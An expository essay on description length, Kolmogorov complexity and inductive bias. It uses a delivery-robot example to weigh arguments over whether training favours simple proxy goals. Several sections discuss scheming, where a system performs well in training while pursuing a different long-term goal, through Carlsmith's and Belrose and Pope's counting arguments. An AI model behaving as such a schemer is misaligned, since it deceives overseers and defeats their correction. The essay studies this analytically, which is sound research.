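# Description length and the goals a trained system will learn

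## What does it mean to measure a goal by its description length?

A thing's description length is the number of bits it takes to specify it in some fixed language. In AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, some people argue that training reaches goals with short descriptions more easily than goals with long ones. People have concluded from this that human values are hard to instill by training, that trained systems will learn simpler goals instead, and that some systems will only pretend to share the goal they were trained on. These conclusions all depend on what is being described and in which language.

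### What training leaves open

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Gradient descent is a method for setting the weights. The training program runs the network on some examples, scores the output with a formula, and uses calculus to find the direction of change in the weights that would most reduce the error. It then moves the weights a small step in that direction and repeats the process. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour, or any goal, into the network by hand.

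The intended goal, the training objective and the learned goal can differ. The intended goal is what the designers want. The training objective is the quantity, such as reward or error, by which training scores the system. The learned goal is the outcome the trained system steers towards, if any. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the learned goal a "mesa-objective" and reserve the term for systems that search internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some criterion. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, so it has no mesa-objective.

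On their account, the learned goal can differ from the training objective because the objective affects the goal only through behaviour. Training picks the weights whose policy (the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does) scores best on the training objective, and the system picks the policy that scores best on its learned goal. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward comes with the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same score, even though the timing of the reward shows that it is given for the lamplight.

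Hubinger and colleagues also imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A slightly richer example is a delivery robot trained in a warehouse where every parcel is red, nothing else is red, and every parcel within reach is one that a customer ordered. The robot's learned goal could be "bring red things", "bring parcels" or "bring what the customer ordered". All three produce the same deliveries and the same score in training, and even a million more red parcels would not distinguish them. Which goal the robot learns must therefore depend on the inductive bias of the training process, which is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Description length is a proposal about what that bias looks like.

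### Kolmogorov complexity and the simplicity prior

The standard way to make "shortest description" exact is to let computer programs be the descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. It has low complexity because a short loop prints it and the number 10,000 takes only 14 bits to write. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one in 2^k strings of length n has a program more than k bits shorter than the string.

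A goal can be written as a string of code, for instance as a function that takes a state of the world and returns a score. No program can compute the complexity K of every string, and a compressor such as gzip gives only a rough upper bound. Figures for a goal's complexity are estimates or illustrations, and the ones below are illustrations.

Often some information is available already and should not count towards the length. Conditional complexity covers this case:

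K(x|y) = min { |p| : U(y, p) = x }

The computer receives y as input, and only the length of the extra program p counts. For a learned goal, the natural choice of y is a world model, the part of the system that represents how the world works. A program that defines "parcel" from raw camera pixels would be long. If the world model already contains the concept of a parcel, the program only needs to refer to it, which may take just a few bits. The literature calls such a reference a pointer.

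To turn lengths into probabilities, we need the programs for U to form a prefix-free set, meaning that no complete program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates this with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Of all infinite sequences of coin flips, half begin with 0, a quarter with 10, an eighth with 110 and an eighth with 111. In general, a fraction 2^-l of the sequences begin with a given codeword of length l. No sequence begins with two different codewords, so these fractions add up to at most 1, which is Kraft's inequality. The same holds for shortest programs, so the sum of 2^-K(x) over all x is at most 1, and 2^-K(x) can serve as a probability distribution (if the sum is less than 1, rescaling the weights leaves the odds unchanged). This distribution is the simplicity prior, in which every extra bit of description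 halves the weight.

As Hutter (2007) points out in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, would by itself permit any decreasing function of K. The reason to choose 2^-K(x) is that it roughly matches the chance that a universal computer prints x when its program is generated by coin flips. This argument doesn't establish whether training a network resembles generating a program that way.

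In a language A, the robot's goals might take 12 bits for "bring red things", 17 for "bring parcels" and 25 for "bring what the customer ordered". The prior odds would then be 32 to 1 (2^5) for red things against parcels, 256 to 1 (2^8) for parcels against orders, and 8,192 to 1 (2^13) for red things against orders. If these are the only candidates, red things get about 97% of the probability, parcels 3%, and orders about 0.01%. Since all three goals fit the training data perfectly, the data don't change these odds. If the robot also had to fetch a single blue parcel in training, that would rule out "bring red things" and give nearly all the probability to "bring parcels", which would still be 256 times as likely as the intended goal.

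The numbers depend heavily on what we leave out of the description length. If we don't count the bits needed to specify a good world model, the three lengths might fall to 3, 4 and 6 bits. Red things would then be only 8 times as probable as orders, and the intended goal would have a probability of about 8%.

### The constant that depends on the language

The 12, 17 and 25 bits belonged to language A, and another language would have given other lengths. The invariance theorem limits how different they can be. For any two universal languages there is a constant C such that, for every x,

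|K_1(x) − K_2(x)| ≤ C

The proof uses a compiler, written in language 1, that translates programs from language 2. Putting the compiler in front of any program in language 2 gives a program in language 1, so K_1(x) can exceed K_2(x) by at most the length of the compiler. Swapping the languages gives the bound in the other direction. The same bound holds for conditional complexity, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out.

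C does not grow with x, so the choice of language hardly matters for a very long object. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly describe the theory as "inherently asymptotic", meaning that it concerns how complexity grows as strings get longer. The exact complexity of one particular string means little, and this applies to a goal of 20 bits, which is a single, very short string.

Suppose a logistics firm designs a language B in which the customer's order is a built-in command but the programmer has to define colour from scratch.

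| Goal | Bits in A | Share of prior in A | Bits in B | Share of prior in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring red things | 12 | 97% | 22 | 0.006% |
| Bring parcels | 17 | 3% | 14 | 1.5% |
| Bring what the customer ordered | 25 | 0.01% | 8 | 98.5% |

No goal's description length in the table has changed by more than 17 bits, and a real compiler is far longer than that. Yet the odds have gone from 8,192 to 1 in favour of red things to 16,384 to 1 in favour of orders. If a change of language can alter each description length by up to C bits, one goal can gain C bits while another loses C, so their ranking is certain to survive the change only if the gap between them is larger than 2C.

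Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 remark on the size of the constant. He said that reasonable languages should agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which makes the complexity of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. But for two short goals, a disagreement of 200 bits would multiply the odds between them by about 10^60. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, calls the dependence on the machine "a fundamental problem" because, for any given sequence, some machine makes it as simple as possible.

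Philosophers know the difficulty from Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a colour word that applies to things already observed if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) applies the puzzle to programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" universal machine with different basic operations, the second program is shorter, and the prediction for the eleventh digit changes from zero to one.

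*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends simplicity priors by arguing that the choice of machine matters for short sequences but matters less as data accumulate, and that putting all prior knowledge in front of the data makes the whole string long from the start. For prediction this seems a good reply, at least in principle, though Neth objects that it works for the ideal, uncomputable predictor, while computable approximations to it do not always converge on one another. The reply helps much less with the robot. No number of additional red parcels would help decide between the three goals, and knowing a lot about warehouses lets a system predict what will happen in them without settling which outcome it should aim at. Joe Carlsmith similarly notes in his report *Scheming AIs* that a preference for simple theories may work because real-world patterns tend to be simple,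 but that on most views of ethics there are no "true goals" for a preference for simple goals to track.

Carlsmith also questions the practice of ignoring the constant, since it is unclear when it matters to an argument about trained systems. For description lengths to be meaningful for short goals, we need a reason to choose one language over others. For a neural network, the network's own weights are at least a natural candidate for that language.

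### Which object has the length

Even with a language in hand, at least four different objects are there to be measured:

- the goal as a formula, such as the few lines of code that score a delivery;
- the policy that achieves it, meaning the full list of what the robot does in every situation;
- the whole program, which includes the world model and the planning procedure along with the goal;
- the weights that the network uses to run that program.

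These lengths can be very different. Checkmate takes a few lines to define, while a network that plays chess well may need millions of weights. The lengths can also favour opposite results, as in a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues. Say a route through one long maze has 1,000 two-way choices, so that writing it down turn by turn takes 1,000 bits. A general procedure for searching any maze might take 300. Pressure for a short program would then favour the search procedure, even if training used only that one maze, and whether or not the goal inside the procedure was the intended one.

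An argument about goals must relate the length of the goal to the length of the rest of the program. Carlsmith reports a toy analysis in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger treats the complexity of the whole program as the sum of the complexities of the world model, the planning procedure and the goal, with competing systems differing only in the goal. Carlsmith is not sure that this is right, because different goals may call for different kinds of reasoning. The robot example supports his doubt. A robot that fetches red things never has to read a label or look up an order, so its program could be shorter by far more than the 13 bits between the two goals. If the robot had to read labels anyway for some other task, most of that extra saving would disappear.

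Carlsmith distinguishes three senses in which people call a trained system simple. One, "re-writing simplicity", is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and likewise depends on the choice of language. Another, "parameter simplicity", is roughly how few of its weights the network needs to encode the algorithm. Although this sense is hazy, he prefers it because it avoids the arbitrary choice of programming language and concerns a resource that gradient descent has to work with. An algorithm that is short in Python may still take many weights to encode. The invariance theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares universal languages and a network of fixed size is not one.

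His remaining sense, "trivial simplicity", calls for caution. Sometimes "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". In a town of a thousand equally likely suspects, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" because more suspects fit it. Occam's razor is a substantive claim that things which are simple by some independent standard are also more probable. Trivial simplicity makes it true by definition.

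The language used to measure description length must be fixed before anyone looks at the results of training, because any probability distribution defines a code. As Bédard derives, the code with the shortest average length gives an outcome of probability p a codeword of about −log p bits. One could therefore train many robots, see which goals turn up most often, give those goals the shortest codewords, and conclude that training favours goals with short descriptions. This conclusion would be correct but would predict nothing, because the codewords were chosen to fit the results.

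### A goal as a short description of behaviour

Description length can also be used to define what a goal is. Suppose the data about an environment, such as the map of a maze, is given. An arbitrary policy is a lookup table with one entry per situation, and its shortest description, even given the map, is about as long as the table. A policy of heading for the exit has a much shorter description: find the exit on the map, reward reaching it, and plan accordingly. This description stays the same length however large the maze becomes. On this proposal, a goal is whatever permits such a short description of a policy, given the data about the environment. The definition has to require a short description because every policy maximises some reward function if the function may be as long and arbitrary as the policy itself.

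A robot that always turns left has a policy that is about as short as possible, but it does nothing to make sure that it can keep turning left, and few people would say that it has a goal. Shortness therefore looks like a necessary condition at best. And if having a goal already implies having a fairly short one, as the proposal implies, then finding short goals in trained systems is little evidence about training. One would have to compare goals that all pass the test, as the robot's three do, and see which of them training produces.

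### Reachability

A goal's reachability is how likely a given training process is to end with a system that pursues that goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the word in a similar sense, for how hard it is for training to find a given algorithm, and they connect this with the path that training takes. Gradient descent moves by small steps that mostly improve the score, so it may never find an excellent algorithm if all the algorithms close to it perform badly.

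This definition of reachability does not involve description length. It is a hypothesis that goals with shorter descriptions are more reachable, and one reason people have offered for it is that a shorter solution leaves more of the network's weights free for other uses. In a strong form of the hypothesis, a goal's reachability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus its description length, in a language fixed beforehand. A weaker form is only that, when two goals fit the training data equally well, training more often produces the shorter one.

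One could test the strong form by training 1,000 robots on the same red parcels, each from different random starting weights, and then putting them in a warehouse with a blue parcel that a customer ordered, a green parcel that nobody ordered, and a red bucket. If the strong form holds with the lengths of language A, about 970 robots will bring the bucket, about 30 will bring both parcels, and only about one in 8,400 would bring just the blue parcel. If it holds with the lengths of language B, nearly all of them will bring only the blue parcel.

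## Why would training reach a simpler goal more easily?

The argument that shorter goals are more reachable has four premises:

1. The training data leave more than one goal open, as they do for the delivery robot whose parcels are all red.
2. A system that pursues a goal must encode it in its weights, and a goal with a shorter description fixes fewer of them.
3. The fewer weights a goal fixes, the more settings of the whole network implement it.
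4. Among the settings that do well in training, training ends at each goal roughly in proportion to the number of settings that implement it.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should expect training to produce a robot that pursues red things more often than one that pursues what the customer ordered. Fixing fewer weights leaves more possible settings, by simple arithmetic. The claim that training is more likely to reach a goal that more settings produce is much harder to defend, and most of the dispute is about it.

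### Free weights

Suppose a network has N weights and each is either 0 or 1. (Real weights take many values, but a computer stores each one as a string of bits, so the argument carries over.) The network has 2^N possible settings. If a goal requires k of the bits to have particular values, and the other N − k can take any values, then 2^(N−k) settings implement the goal. Their share of all settings is

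2^(N−k) / 2^N = 2^−k

A network of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible settings. A goal that fixes 5 of the bits can be produced by 2^15 = 32,768 settings, or 1 in 32, while a goal that fixes 12 can be produced by 2^8 = 256, or 1 in 4,096. The simpler goal therefore has 128 times as many settings. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it would be the same for a network of 20 billion bits.

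Most settings perform badly, and training rules them out. Suppose 40,000 settings remain. If both goals lead to perfect scores, all of their settings are among the 40,000. A random draw is then still 128 times as likely to give the shorter goal as the longer one (82% versus 0.6%).

This calculation counts only one encoding for each goal. If the network could encode the 12-bit goal in 128 different ways that don't overlap, that goal would have 128 × 256 = 32,768 settings, the same number as the shorter goal. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the program. If the shorter goal also needed 2 bits for recognising red and the longer one 8 bits for reading labels, they would fix 7 and 20 bits in total, and the ratio would rise from 128 to 8,192.

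### The coding theorem

There is a theorem about random programs that closely resembles the count of free weights. Feed coin flips to a universal computer U as its program, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x and halts:

m(x) = sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p with U(p) = x

The shortest program for x already contributes 2^−K(x), because that fraction of all flip sequences begins with it and the computer never reads the later flips. The later flips play the part of the free weights. But longer programs that print x also contribute. One might worry that some object with no short program has so many long ones that it comes up more often than a simple object. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, rules this out up to a constant factor C that doesn't depend on x:

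2^−K(x) ≤ m(x) ≤ C · 2^−K(x)

The proof shows that an object with many long programs must also have a short one. We run all programs in parallel and keep a running total, for each x, of the probability of the programs that have printed it so far. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, 2^−n, we give x a codeword of length n + 1. The codewords for x then use at most m(x) of the available probability, so all the codewords satisfy Kraft's inequality and can form a prefix-free code. The shortest codeword for x is at most two bits longer than −log m(x). A fixed decoding program can repeat the procedure and turn that codeword back into x, so K(x) is at most −log m(x) plus a constant.

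For a universal computer, then, saying that many programs produce an output is nearly the same as saying that a short program produces it. This is of limited help with goals, because the theorem has the same two limits as the invariance theorem. Its constant could easily be much larger than the 7-bit difference between the two goals in the 20-bit network, and it doesn't apply to a network of fixed size, where many weight settings might produce a function that has no short description. How often this happens is an empirical question, though Hubinger and colleagues cite early evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty for complexity.

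### Compact search procedures and their goals

Hubinger and colleagues give more practical reasons for expecting training to favour short solutions. They think almost every training method has some bias towards simplicity. Designers can add one on purpose, by penalising the weights or forcing parts of the network to share them. The architecture can also produce one without anyone intending it. And a network has limited capacity, so training that rewards performance will tend to get as much performance as it can from that capacity.

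The pressure from limited room differs from the count of free weights because training uses the spare bits, whereas in that count they could take any values. In the 20-bit network, a 5-bit goal leaves 15 bits for steering around shelves and a 12-bit goal leaves 8. If good steering takes 10 bits, only the robot with the shorter goal has room for it. But in a network with billions of weights, saving 7 bits would hardly matter. Limited room seems too weak a pressure to determine which of two short goals a network learns, although it could well make the network learn a compact procedure rather than an enormous table.

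The 2019 argument is mainly about that second choice. A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for that, but searching through possible moves with the help of learned rules of thumb works in all three. As in the long maze, the procedure for finding moves takes far less space than a list of them. Search has no advantage when the data have no structure to compress, as when a classifier has to learn random labels.

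Hubinger and colleagues add a toy model in which the variety of the environment matters. Suppose an environment contains M situations and each needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend them on tuning the policy for each situation, in which case the effort gets divided by M. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure, which then contributes x bits in every situation it meets. The best choice of x maximises

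(P − f(x)) / M + x

As a made-up example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, so tuning supplies 997.5 bits per situation and search only 5. With 1,000 situations, it is best to put everything into search, which supplies 100 bits per situation, while tuning alone would supply 10. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. They also expect a penalty on running time to have the opposite effect from a penalty on length, because searching is slow and stored rules of thumb are fast. A real training process may well contain both pressures.

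If training produces a search procedure, the procedure needs a criterion for telling good plans from bad ones. Any criterion that picks good plans in training will do, and the training objective may be one of the longer candidates. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected organisms for how well they passed on their genes, but it produced humans, who mostly don't care how common their genes are. A proxy goal might have been shorter in this case because a brain that valued the spread of its genes would need a concept of genes and some way to tell how its actions affected them. Hunger, pain and warmth are signals that already reach the brain, so a goal built from them takes few extra bits, and for most of prehistory it would have led to much the same behaviour.

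The comparison with evolution is imperfect, partly because gradient descent lacks one source of pressure toward simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues note that evolution selects strings of DNA, which specify the brain only indirectly, and that this creates pressure to compress the brain's structure. Gradient descent instead sets every weight directly.

### Large targets and quickly found ones

Gradient descent follows improvements in the score rather than searching at random, so it can reach a goal with few settings before one with many. Suppose that a 5-bit goal doesn't improve the score until all five bits are right. Random guessing will take 32 tries on average to find it. Now suppose that the score for a 12-bit goal improves with every correct bit. A search that flips one bit at a time and keeps the flips that help will find the whole goal in at most 12 tries. This is faster than the average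 for the 5-bit goal, even though the 12-bit goal has only 1/128 as many settings.

Gyges makes this point in *Counting Arguments and AI* with an example from biology. The proteins people use to see red and green are about 96% alike. Random assembly would practically never produce either, but evolution can get from one to the other in small steps. The size of the space of possible proteins hardly matters, as long as there is a slope that evolution can climb. Gyges directs the point at Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, and at others who stress how vast the space of possible minds is and how few of those minds would care about humans. Developers start from human data and existing systems rather than drawing minds from that space at random.

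This objection to arguing from the size of the space seems right, but it is less reassuring about proxy goals. Gradient descent follows improvements in the training score, and two goals with the same final score are equally good by that measure. Training on human data may start the system closer to the intended goal than to its proxies, but someone would have to show this for the particular goals and training process.

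### The parallel with overfitting

The best-known criticism of the counting argument, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), goes further and denies that such counts are evidence of anything. It replies to an argument about scheming that Carlsmith sets out in his report. A schemer is a system that performs well in training to serve a different, longer-term goal. Very many goals could lead a system to scheme, while a system that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

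Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network overfits if it gives the right answers on its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitted network can do almost anything on new examples. In this sense, more networks overfit than generalise, so we should expect training to produce overfitting.

They work this out for an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

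19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer on all 992 addition problems in the training set. A function drawn at random from these has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting any given new problem right, and the share that get more than half of the new problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. Yet networks trained on this task learn to add new numbers. Wider networks also usually generalise better in practice, although they can represent more functions, most of them bad, and so by the same reasoning should generalise worse.

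Belrose and Pope argue that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. They cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks with an extra term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same data gave 98.5%. The bad networks were usually close to the good ones in the space of weights, but ordinary training still didn't find them.

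So counting the functions that fit the data is a very bad way to predict what training produces, and both sides agree on this.

### Functions and settings

Hubinger replied that one has to count programs or weight settings, and that counting functions is never sound. He gave the example of points on a straight line. A huge number of programs implement the line, not just one, because one can take the shortest and add comments or any other bits that do nothing. There are also many ways to memorise the points, because a program that memorises them can do anything elsewhere.

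Suppose that in the 20-bit network, the rule for addition fixes 5 bits. Memorising the training answers instead fixes 10 bits, and another 6, which can take any values, determine the network's answers to new problems.

| What the network learns | Number of functions | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for addition | 1 | 32,768 |
| Memorised answers | 64 | 1,024 |

If we count functions, we should expect memorising by 64 to 1, but if we count settings, we should expect the rule by 32 to 1. The overfitting parallel therefore refutes the first way of counting, and the success of neural networks is what we should expect from the second.

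But it is unclear whether anyone has made the argument by counting settings. Critics pointed to a talk in which Hubinger compared kinds of systems and said that there was essentially only one system of the best kind. This is hard to read as a statement about weights. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so a layer of ten different units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. If this multiplied the settings of every goal equally, the ratios between goals would not change. Hubinger replied that the talk was simplified. He also granted that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do the count, which is why he usually reasons with a simpler stand-in, such as a prior that favours small circuits.

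Belrose objected to using programs or circuits as stand-ins for networks, because gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different lengths. The claim that one kind of goal has more weight settings than another is therefore empirical, and it could easily be false. The argument can keep its form by counting weight settings instead of functions, but someone still has to provide those counts.

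### Counting and simplicity

In a later discussion under the essay, one commenter argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. A list of goals that begins with "aardvark" and "abacus" is far longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". The string "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program specifies only "the goal is", whatever bits come next become the goal. Because the shorter specification leaves those bits free, it allows many different goals.

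Suppose that in the 20-bit network, 3 bits encode the instruction to pursue whatever goal the next 12 bits name. One setting in 8 contains this instruction. The 12 bits can name 4,096 goals, one of which is the intended goal. Each goal fixes 15 bits and so has the same share of settings, 1 in 32,768. No unintended goal is more likely than the intended one, but the unintended goals together are 4,095 times as likely. Training can therefore reach an unintended goal that is no simpler than the intended one, whereas "bring red things" is more likely than "bring what the customer ordered" because it is shorter.

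This only works if all those goals lead to good performance in training. A robot that wanted the warehouse painted blue would have no reason to deliver parcels, and training would soon change it. The commenter assumed a system capable enough to foresee this and deliver the parcels to keep its goal, in which case almost any goal would fit the training data. He accepted that without such scheming, counting arguments would be negligible evidence. If a system doesn't reason about its own training, the only candidates are goals that happen to call for the same deliveries.

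Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument, but less successfully. In the parody, an overfitted network could give the same answer to every new problem, and a constant is about as simple as a function can be, so training should prefer overfitting. Carlsmith replied that a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant doesn't look simple, and a rough calculation supports him. Each sum takes about 14 bits to write down, so a table of the 992 training answers takes about 14,000 bits, plus whatever is needed to recognise which problems are in the table. A program for addition is far shorter. Belrose and Pope count only the description length of what the network does outside the training set, and leave out the length of what it does on the training set.

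Their other, better objection to the simplicity argument is that "simple" can just mean "likely", which is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. The share of weight settings avoids this problem because we can define it before seeing what training produces.

A participant in the same discussion reasonably asked what counting adds if simplicity already provides the weights. In a lottery, every ticket has the same chance and most lose, so counting is enough to show that any given ticket will probably lose. But if a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about the bias are wrong. Another participant answered that you multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability, and that some such weighting was always part of the argument. This is correct, but people often state the argument without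 the weighting. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that an AI would steer towards something other than what its developers trained it for because "there are many ways to perform well in training". Taken alone, this reasoning would also imply that language models can't learn to follow unfamiliar instructions, but they do, even in other languages when most of their instruction training was in English.

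### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope see a more basic problem than the choice between functions and settings. They think the argument about scheming and its parody both rely on the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule seems to work for dice because people make dice so that each side comes up equally often. Its answer also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only two possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

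They mention Bertrand's paradox, which shows the difficulty with exact numbers. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point on a random radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats different things as equally likely, and "random chord" doesn't specify which method to use.

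The same thing happens with goals. Indifference could mean giving equal probability to each of the robot's three goals, to each sentence that describes a goal, or to each setting of the weights. Belrose and Pope conclude that indifference is invalid in general and that no counting argument has a valid starting point.

This conclusion seems too strong for weight settings. Bertrand's question has no answer because nobody has specified how the chord is drawn. For a network, a program draws the starting weights from a distribution the developers chose, and gradient descent then changes them repeatably. We can ask how likely this process is to produce each goal, just as we can ask how often a particular chord-drawing machine draws long chords, without assuming that any two outcomes are equally likely. The objection does apply to arguments that ignore the process and rely only on the number of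 conceivable goals.

### Goals apart from behaviour

Belrose and Pope also consider a way to save the argument about scheming from their parody. The philosopher Michael Huemer applies the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI has a separate slot for its goal, and the content of the slot explains its behaviour, one might treat different goals as equally likely without treating different behaviours as equally likely. Belrose and Pope call this picture of an AI goal realism and reject it. They favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns habits that different situations trigger, and that talk of goals summarises the resulting behaviour.

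They also argue from engineering that a system whose goal could be swapped freely would have to keep all the information that any possible goal might need, and that specialising is more efficient. They then give an example in which an explicit internal objective doesn't amount to a goal. A hospital's planning system asks a language model for several surgical plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Generating more plans would produce ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as a plan in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning plots to prevent lawsuits.

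The example shows that a scoring rule inside a system can fail to describe the whole system's goal, but not that it always does. Carlsmith replied that people buy flights to New York because they want to go there, and that their idea of the goal seems to be part of the explanation. A system that plans as people do would literally have a goal.

The argument about short goals doesn't depend on a goal slot. The robot that brings the bucket and the robot that brings the parcels behave differently in the new warehouse, whatever one thinks about their inner goals. One can drop the word "goal" and ask which of the behaviours that fit the red parcels more weight settings produce. Belrose and Pope list it as an open question which patterns in the training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Goal reductionism does threaten the version with the 12-bit slot, where most of the unintended goals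 came from an arbitrary string that the rest of the program would pursue.

### An appeal to uncertainty

Carlsmith prefers what he calls the hazy counting argument to the strict count. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that there also seemed to be lots of ways to overfit.

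Carlsmith replied with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, we should take seriously the possibility that he had Chinese food. We then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. A guess based on numbers alone would have been wrong about the golf, but that tells us little about which restaurant he chose. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tried training, and that the worry turning out to be wrong doesn't show that training avoids schemers. To show that, one would have to identify the property that training selects for and check whether schemers have it. People usually name simplicity, which raises again the question of which goals are simple.

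The hazy argument is a sound reason not to dismiss a possibility. It also explains why Belrose and Pope's final estimate, that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, doesn't follow from the failure of the strict count. But the argument doesn't yield a probability, and any direct evidence about which goals training tends to produce should override it. It also isn't specifically about description length, so it can't support the claim that shorter goals are easier to reach.

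### Weighing the settings

The argument survives these objections only as a weighted count. For each goal, this count adds up the probabilities that training ends at each parameter setting that does well in training and gives the system that goal. The sum is the goal's reachability by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone shows how it relates to description length.

That connection depends on two conditions. First, goals with short descriptions must have larger shares of the settings, when the descriptions are written in the network's own encoding and include all the supporting machinery. Second, gradient descent must end at those settings roughly in proportion to their share. If a smoother route to the 12-bit goal led training to reach each of its settings 128 times as often as each setting of the 5-bit goal, the shorter goal would lose its whole advantage.

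Networks generalise, which is some evidence for both parts, but this evidence only concerns the choice between rules and tables of memorised answers. A rule for addition is thousands of bits shorter than such a table, so almost any reasonable measure of length would give the same ranking. "Bring red things", "bring parcels" and "bring what the customer ordered" are all rules that extend to new warehouses without memorising anything. A network that reliably avoids overfitting could learn any of the three, and their lengths may differ by only a few bits.

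## Do neural networks favour functions with short descriptions?

Researchers have counted how many of a network's weight settings produce each function, but nobody has done this for goals, which are harder to identify. The experiments on functions test whether simple functions have a larger share of the weight settings, and whether gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as its share would suggest.

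### Networks with random weights

One can estimate a function's share of the weight settings by drawing the weights at random many times, without training, and recording which function each network computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this with a very small network in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units, and outputs 0 or 1. The units are ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Seven binary inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so a function can be written as a string of 128 outputs. There are 2^128 such strings, about 3.4 × 10^38, and the network can produce almost all of them.

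If all these functions had equal shares, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions. In samples of up to that size, however, the same functions kept coming up. The probability of the function with rank r in the list, from most to least common, was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

By this formula, about one random network in 89 computes the most common function, and the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude from the most common function to the rarest. That range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few to measure a probability of 10^−40.

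Every function with a high probability was also simple, in that it had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues used this measure as a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It comes from a method of file compression that reads the string from left to right and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. A larger dictionary means a higher complexity, so repetitive strings have a lower complexity than irregular ones.

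They expected this because of an earlier theoretical result, which limits the probability of a function f to

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

K̃ is the computable stand-in for K, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound resembles the coding theorem, but it also covers networks of a fixed size. It mainly requires that the map from weights to functions is simple to describe and that many settings of the weights give the same function. Because it is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that a network has any bias, and a simple function can still be rare.

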